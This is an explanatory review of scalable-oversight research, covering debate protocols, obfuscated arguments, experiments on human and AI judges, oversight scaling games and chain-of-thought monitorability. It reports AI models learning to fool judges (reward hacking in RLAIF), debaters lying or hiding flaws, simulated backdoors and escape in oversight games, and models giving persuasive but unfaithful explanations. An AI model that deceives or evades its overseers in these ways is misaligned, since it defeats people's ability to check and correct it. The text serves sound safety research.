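The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a task that takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, little more than the task itself, and it can beat a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. For example, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes training a model to write legal contracts by showing a person the same small number of sentences from each contract, whatever its length. The guarantee also covers human judges who sometimes give different answers to the same question.

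However, the debater has to expand every shortcut it uses into steps that people can judge. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a version people can judge takes the cube of that number, the debaters have to work through a billion steps. The engineer in the bridge example may have no such version. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed obfuscated arguments as a problem for future work.

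Brown-Cohen and Irving later considered testing whether a debater could solve problems similar to those it made claims about. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the debater which range contained a factor. If the copy couldn't answer, the debater probably couldn't do it for RSA-2048 either. But an honest debater may solve one problem and fail at another, and nobody had a general way to show that two problems were equally hard.

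### An opponent who estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting questions but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

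In each round Alice receives the following payoff, and Bob loses the same amount:

s × a × (v − p)

- p is Bob's probability for the claim under discussion.
- a is 1 if Alice says that p is too low, −1 if Alice says it is too high, and 0 if Alice accepts it.
- v is 1 if the claim counts as true and 0 if it counts as false. In the last round, the person decides. In earlier rounds, a random draw from Bob's own probabilities for the subclaims decides, so Bob loses by giving estimates that don't fit together.
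- s is the stake, which grows by a fixed factor each round and reaches 1 in the last.

Alice also gets a small payment at the start if the answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice submits a faulty program and splits the claim that it works into claims about its ten parts. She and her opponent, Bob, both know that one part is faulty, but neither can tell which. Bob says that the program doesn't work and gives each part a 90 per cent chance of working. If Alice picks a part and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Bob's inability to find the flaw doesn't help Alice, because she can't find it either.

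Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep the average payoff for false answers close to zero. Bob needs only a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, but that multiple grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

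The proof also doesn't give developers a way to build this Bob. It constructs Bob's estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that need oversight. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good strategy. Bob must also have access to the same learned shortcuts as Alice. One of the designers said in an online discussion that a stronger or very different Alice could produce arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

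### True arguments that lose

Bob can also be dishonest. Suppose the program works and Alice knows it, but Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the program but only 10 percentage points wrong about each part, so Alice earns just 0.1 for exposing the mistake. With three levels of ten subclaims, there are 1,000 parts, and Bob can give each a 99.9 per cent chance of working, which reduces Alice's reward to 0.001. A liar with one hidden fault would get the same reward in 999 debates out of 1,000.

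For true claims to win reliably, the argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. More precisely, if each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the answer they produce must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. Li and colleagues later used ρ to measure sensitivity in their example of the 99 papers. For a claim that needs all ten parts of a program to work, ρ is 10.

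With a stable argument, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of levels. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1/256. This is small, but it doesn't shrink as the number of subclaims grows, as long as ρ stays the same.

Only the guarantee that true claims can win depends on stability. False claims earn almost nothing on average even when Alice uses an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The original 2025 version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

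Rejecting a true argument is safe when the argument is for an action that people can decline to take, but not when it is a warning. If Alice knows that a chemical plant will leak, but can show this only through a long chain of steps that must all hold, her warning may carry no more weight under the protocol than a false alarm.

### How much the repair changes

In a discussion after the paper came out, Barnes praised its mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. Barnes also thought the title "avoiding obfuscation" was slightly misleading.

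Another participant asked why it wasn't a significant advance to show that obfuscation can stop true claims from winning but can't help false ones win. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem. Judges can already stop liars from using obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but they then ignore honest arguments of the same kind. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

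Unlike a rule of ignoring suspicious arguments, the theorem describes payoffs under which a system gains nothing by lying, even when nobody can recognise an obfuscated argument. But Barnes is right that this doesn't make overseers epistemically competitive with the system. Even if it never successfully lies to them, they still can't learn what it has worked out through long, fragile arguments.

Barnes saw two remaining reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they might be hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the 2020 experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is that a protocol might be able to recognise when debaters could find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician defending the proof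 of a primality test can often quickly tell whether a step is right, but nobody can do the same for claims about the factors of RSA-2048.

### Limits that later theory found

Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee in October 2026. In their protocol, Bob objects to sensitive splits or follows a random path, so he no longer has to estimate whether anything is true. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The new guarantee also holds for every individual question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

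The new protocol works for the same stable arguments as the old one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better, so debate helps little with fragile arguments. Suppose an argument has ten levels, and every claim needs both of its subclaims to be true. Then ρ is 2, and the tree has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves. To be right at least 90 per cent of the time, the judge and an honest Bob would together have to look up at least 820 human answers, whatever the rules of the debate.

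Mathematicians have overcome similar limits for ordinary computer programs by using the program's code rather than only its answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person's judgement, but they leave open whether debaters could use some other knowledge of how people judge. If Bob learned to recognise bad steps, as Barnes hopes, he might not need to look up so many answers.

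A similar condition applies when there is no opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable systems and a reason for one of them to be truthful. They show that a weak checker can instead question a single system if the result would stay the same when a small share of the human answers were wrong. Suppose a result can be false only if more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong. If the result is false, 300 random checks will find a wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time, even if the full computation uses a billion answers.

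Checking becomes laborious again if the result depends on every answer, because one error could be anywhere. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people or rephrasing questions. This helps with occasional human mistakes, but not if one missing fact would overturn the conclusion.

### Which questions have stable arguments

Questions with a lot of separate evidence are the most promising. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be low in empirical science and law, where no single study or witness usually decides a question. Whether a drug works is a good example if many trials tested it and most found a clear benefit. The trials needn't be perfectly independent, because if several used the same doubtful method, Bob can lower the probability of all of them.

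Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. This doesn't solve the problem for the many unstable arguments that aren't mathematical. In the discussion of the protocol, a reader gave the example of whether the largest person in the world is male. The answer can depend on a tiny difference between the averages for men and women, because such a difference has a large effect on who is at the extreme.

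Claims that nothing is wrong are often unstable too, and they matter most for oversight. If a program has 1,000 parts and a security hole in any of them would let an attacker in, the claim that it is secure has a ρ of 1,000. More evidence about each part makes a mistake about that part less likely, but the claim still depends on all 1,000. The X-and-only-X problem has the same form, since overseers want to know that no part of a design serves a hidden purpose.

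A different design could make such a claim stable. If an attacker needed holes in at least 100 of the 1,000 parts, ρ would be 10. Engineers already use backups so that no single fault causes a disaster, and the same approach could make a system easier to debate. But this is much harder against an adversary that can put faults where the backups don't help.

### Training debaters, and what would settle the matter

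Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages, with stronger models in place of human judges. Neither player learned its role. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50 per cent even though it could read the passage.

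Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the models were weak and the debates shallow. It also didn't test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation, because they had no set of arguments with hidden flaws. They propose running that test only after researchers have reliable verdicts, sensible splits and a well-calibrated estimator.

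A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a third judged them. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. With a critic, its accuracy rose further and levelled off. Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the best accuracy without a critic and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers.

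But critics also tried to win with bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's visible output, because accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit. The experiment shows that an opponent can make training more accurate, but competition mathematics doesn't test whether a debater can hide one false step in a long argument that depends on human judgement.

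A better test would use questions whose answers the researchers know and whose best arguments range from very stable to very fragile. The researchers would train some provers to defend true answers and others to hide flaws, and would use estimators of similar ability and well-trained human judges. Barnes wanted such experiments to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, since a statistically significant improvement could still leave many errors.

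Some questions should depend on knowledge that experts have trouble explaining. One proposal from the discussion is to ask whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to explain why the textbook's proof is more natural. Mathematicians often know from experience which proof is more natural.

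The repair would work in practice if dishonest provers rarely won, even after long training and with longer arguments, and honest provers nearly always won on questions they could answer. If dishonest provers kept winning, training would not be producing the Bob described in the theorem. If dishonest provers lost but honest provers did too whenever their best argument was fragile, the protocol could discourage lies, but developers would need another way to learn much of what the system knows.

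## How well people judge systems stronger than themselves

Even when honesty is the best strategy in a debate, debate works only if the judge can usually recognise the better argument. Researchers test this by choosing questions whose answers they already know and judges who know less or reason less well than the debaters, then counting how often the judges are right. Early experiments gave people short arguments about long reading passages. By 2026, people and AI models were judging systems far more capable than any that existed when this work began.

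### Early tests that hid a text from the judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of debate experiments so far as mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about passages they couldn't read in full and showed them arguments for competing answers, but debates of one or two turns didn't help. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judges couldn't see. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further.

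Debate's advantage came partly from being compared with an adviser that had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in Michael's consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider it fairer to compare debate with an adviser that argues for its own answer.

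Hiding a text from the judge also creates an unusual kind of gap, because a debater can close it by quoting the text. If the question is who stole a necklace in a story, an honest debater can quote the sentence in which the gardener pockets it, and the judge then knows everything that matters. Quotation can't close a gap in reasoning ability in the same way. A chess novice already sees every piece that a grandmaster sees, so pointing at the board doesn't close the gap between them. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

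In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing a gap in reasoning ability by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Results varied by task. When judges could see all the material, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

In the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Most debate experiments don't test for this effect, because they only instruct the debaters to argue a side and don't train them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment at Google DeepMind did train models against a judge, but the judge was another AI model.

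### People judging debates between recent models

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, recruited online, without hiding a text. They asked about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main test, each person chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

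Among people who read debates, the share of right answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain. But the debate readers could have raised their score to about 50 per cent by guessing at random. After the debates, 53 of 92 people were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 11. The result is better evidence that a debate can weaken false beliefs than that people can judge debates reliably.

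Voting helped small groups judge more accurately. When they voted after reading a debate, with more weight for confident votes, they were right 65.3 per cent of the time, up from 45.8 per cent before reading it. Discussing the debate with other judges brought no further improvement. People were also right more often when they felt sure. Overall, 61 per cent of verdicts were right, compared with 75 per cent of those in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer who acted only on these confident verdicts would have set aside nearly three quarters of the cases.

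The gap was again mostly in knowledge. Someone with a search engine could probably have answered many of these questions in half an hour, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with an argument they couldn't follow.

### AI models as judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so developers would like to use them in training. In the same study, AI judges gained less from debate than human judges did. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. It also fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, although that fall could be due to chance.

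Adding judges didn't solve the problem. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave the copies differing beliefs, and let them discuss each debate. Judges who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while those who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models, though with only three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance.

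In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judge claims about Covid and the climate. Both gained more accuracy from a single adviser who argued for the truth than from a debate, but lost a lot when the adviser argued for a falsehood. Accuracy varied less with debate, which matters to an overseer who doesn't know whether the adviser is honest.

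Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tried five pairs of models and scored the judges with equal weight on correct and incorrect solutions. In three pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when the proposer defended its solution alone. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

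The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one pair where the critic did not help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 per cent, because it had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

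The critic helped even when the judge was much weaker. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5 per cent, yet the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In these puzzles, a critic can point to one square of a grid that breaks the proposed rule for the judge to check. Exposing a flaw in a research plan may take many exchanges, and Elasky and colleagues didn't test such tasks. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

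### People with AI help

In practice, overseers will have AI assistants, and how those assistants help affects how well overseers judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and an AI model with a search engine 87.7 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest produced about 30 more right answers than the AI alone, raising accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

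The total rose to 91.3 per cent when people working on those sentences could see the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Even the search results and quotations alone stopped helping as people became more practised.

A broader comparison in 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, was less encouraging. It had 416 people work on 3,957 items, with tasks that included spotting lies, false statements and dangerous plans by AI agents. Groups of three unaided people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. They made different mistakes, and the people were right on 36.7 per cent of the items that the model got wrong, or roughly 500 out of 1,370.

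Other people saw the model's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. They were right on only 20.6 per cent of the roughly 280 items that the model got wrong. They did better where the model was right, so their average accuracy hardly changed and did not reveal the loss. On a test of detecting deception, when the model's top answer was wrong but another of the three was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. The comparison was observational, so the model's help may not have caused the whole difference.

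Someone who knew in each case whether to trust the people or the model would have been right 78 per cent of the time. The researchers tried to automate that choice, using 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than always trusting whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

These results make it less certain that AI help will let overseers know as much as the systems they oversee. An assistant can give people knowledge they lack, but it can also pass on its own mistakes. If the assistant is closely related to the system being overseen, it may be wrong about the same things.

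### Success as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap widens. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and had AI models of different strengths play both roles. From the results they gave every model two scores per game, one as overseer and one as the system. The scores work like the Elo ratings of chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

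1 / (1 + 10ᵈ),

where d is the system's score minus the overseer's, divided by 400. With equal scores the overseer wins half the time. If the system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with general capability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat among models too weak to play it, rise in a straight line among more capable ones, and level off once models play as well as possible. They found this pattern in a simple game where players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Weak models played badly, skill rose steadily among stronger ones, and the best models found the winning strategy and could improve no further.

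The table gives their estimates for a system 400 points above its overseer in general capability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out by discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5 per cent |
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7 per cent |
| Backdoor code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0 per cent |
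| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a role-played story | 9.4 per cent |

Debate's score of 51.7 per cent is almost no better than guessing, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so Debate's much higher score doesn't show that it is safer.

In the main debate test, judges did better when they were more capable, but greater capability didn't help debaters win. In the code game, extra capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers won mainly because more of their hidden functions worked, not because the functions were harder to detect. Their working functions were as easy to detect as weaker attackers' working functions.

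The estimates assume that overseers can use a chain of models like the one Christiano proposed, in which every step has to succeed. Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage in the game over systems of equal general capability, and that each extra point of general capability adds one point to performance in both roles. Overseers then succeed 9 per cent of the time if they try to oversee a system 800 points above them in one step. Two steps of 400 points each raise this to 25 per cent, and four steps of 200 raise it to 33 per cent. With eight steps of 100, it falls to 27 per cent because there are more steps that can fail.

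Without the initial advantage, splitting the gap into a chain of smaller steps lowers the chance of success. One step of 800 points succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and two steps of 400 succeed 0.8 per cent. Christiano's plan to keep the gaps small therefore depends on finding methods that favour the overseer when the two sides are equally capable.

The overseers in these games were AI models. The systems they oversaw were only following instructions to act deceptively, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The chain also treats each step as independent, although a model that evades oversight may corrupt the oversight of every later model. The numbers are therefore most useful for comparing oversight methods, and Engels and colleagues want others to repeat the measurements in more realistic settings.

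### Whether checking is easier than doing

Hopes for oversight across larger gaps in ability often start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Computer science has a large class of problems, called NP, whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers believe some of them are very slow to solve. Wentworth objects that NP, by definition, leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but there is no general method for telling whether any given program will stop. A reviewer can reject every program they don't understand and ask for a simpler one. This works well with a cooperative programmer, but less well with one who is looking for programs the reviewer will wrongly accept.

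In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth uses ordinary shopping to argue that checking is often hard. When Wentworth researches something around the house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, it usually turns out to be bad in ways that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and that this difference explains most of their disagreement about delegating alignment research to AI.

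Christiano didn't join the discussion, but participants who shared much of his outlook rejected this description. They believed only that checking is easier than doing, not that checking is easy. A buyer can tell that a chair is comfortable or that a pepper grinder works without being able to make either. On this view, a refrigerator's hidden faults matter only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them.

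Wentworth replied that oversight can fail because of a single crucial property that is hard to check. If a system will kill people unless it has that property, and nobody can tell whether it does, checking everything else won't save them. Wentworth's candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it will build another AI. One participant answered that people can detect some kinds of deception, and that each case they catch is evidence about what their training produces, so they can stop or change the training. The participant thought this approach had a fairly low chance of working for developers who were determined to build a powerful AI anyway.

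Checking can also be harder when it covers more of a project. A programmer in the discussion could review a colleague's finished feature faster than they could have written it themselves. But they often couldn't say whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project, and they would rather have made that decision than reviewed it. An overseer who can approve each part of an AI's research may likewise struggle to judge whether the research programme makes sense.

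Elasky and colleagues found that models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems alone could correctly judge whether a solution was right 76 to 91 per cent of the time. The comparison favours judging, because a model that guesses will be right about half the time when judging a solution and almost never when producing one.

The dispute also tends to mix up whether a system finds its own work easier to check than to do with whether a less capable overseer can check that work. Oversight depends on the second. A grandmaster may find it easier to check a move than to find it, but this doesn't help a novice who can do neither. In the experiment, the critic's advantage over the judge predicted whether debate succeeded. Every model had a gap between its own checking and solving, including those in the pairs where debate failed.

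### Losing sight of the reasoning

Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Earlier models had to work through such problems in writing, so overseers could check a step without being able to solve the problem, notice an assumption that the final answer left out, or catch a model planning to cheat. Overseers who see only the answer have to judge it as a whole. If they ask for an explanation, the model may give one that persuades them but doesn't describe how it reached the answer.

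This is also a loss for factorised oversight. Written reasoning is already divided into steps that helpers can share out and check. Without it, someone has to work out how to split up the checking, perhaps for an answer the model reached in a way no person would. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without written steps. The researchers expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

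### Gaps larger than any tested

No experiment has yet had people judge a system that reasons better than every expert in the subject. In the experiments so far, the judges were mostly members of the public, and specialists could have answered many of the questions. At best, people working with AI still misjudged about one sentence in 11, even though each sentence was short and anyone could search for evidence. People would need to be far more reliable than that before approving a plan that could be catastrophic if it were wrong.

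The evidence suggests that oversight will succeed less often at larger gaps, but it doesn't show how much less. Estimated success in the four games generally fell as the overseen system became more capable, though in debate it could hardly fall below the rate expected from guessing. Judges might do better than the fitted lines predict if strong critics learn to reduce a dispute to something anyone can check, as they did with the logic puzzles. Judges might do much worse if there is a point beyond which they can't follow either side. Straight lines fitted to the models of 2025 can't show whether such a point exists.

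Researchers could test this by having the same strong debaters argue before judges ranging from school pupils to specialists. The judges would differ in ability and training but see the same material. Researchers would first train the debaters to win before these judges, rewarding them equally for winning on the right or wrong side. They would then measure how judges' accuracy changed as the gap in ability between debaters and judges grew, publish a prediction for the largest gap, and test it. If such predictions held in several subjects, it would be reasonable to extrapolate slightly beyond human experts. If accuracy collapsed without warning at some gap, nobody could safely rely on that extrapolation.

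In mathematics, researchers could also test experts on statements too hard for them to prove. A computer-checked proof would establish that a statement was true even if no mathematician could have proved it. Researchers could withhold the proof from a group of specialists and have them judge a debate between two AI systems about the statement, conducted in ordinary language. Mathematical arguments are often fragile, so success would be impressive, but researchers would learn less from a failure about subjects with many separate lines of evidence.

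The experiment would also need many more cases than past studies, and would have to count approved wrong answers and rejected right answers separately. To be 95 per cent confident that judges approve fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong answers, researchers would have to show them about 3,000 wrong answers and see none approved. Even if all 92 people in the main debate test had chosen correctly, their true error rate could still have been 3 per cent.
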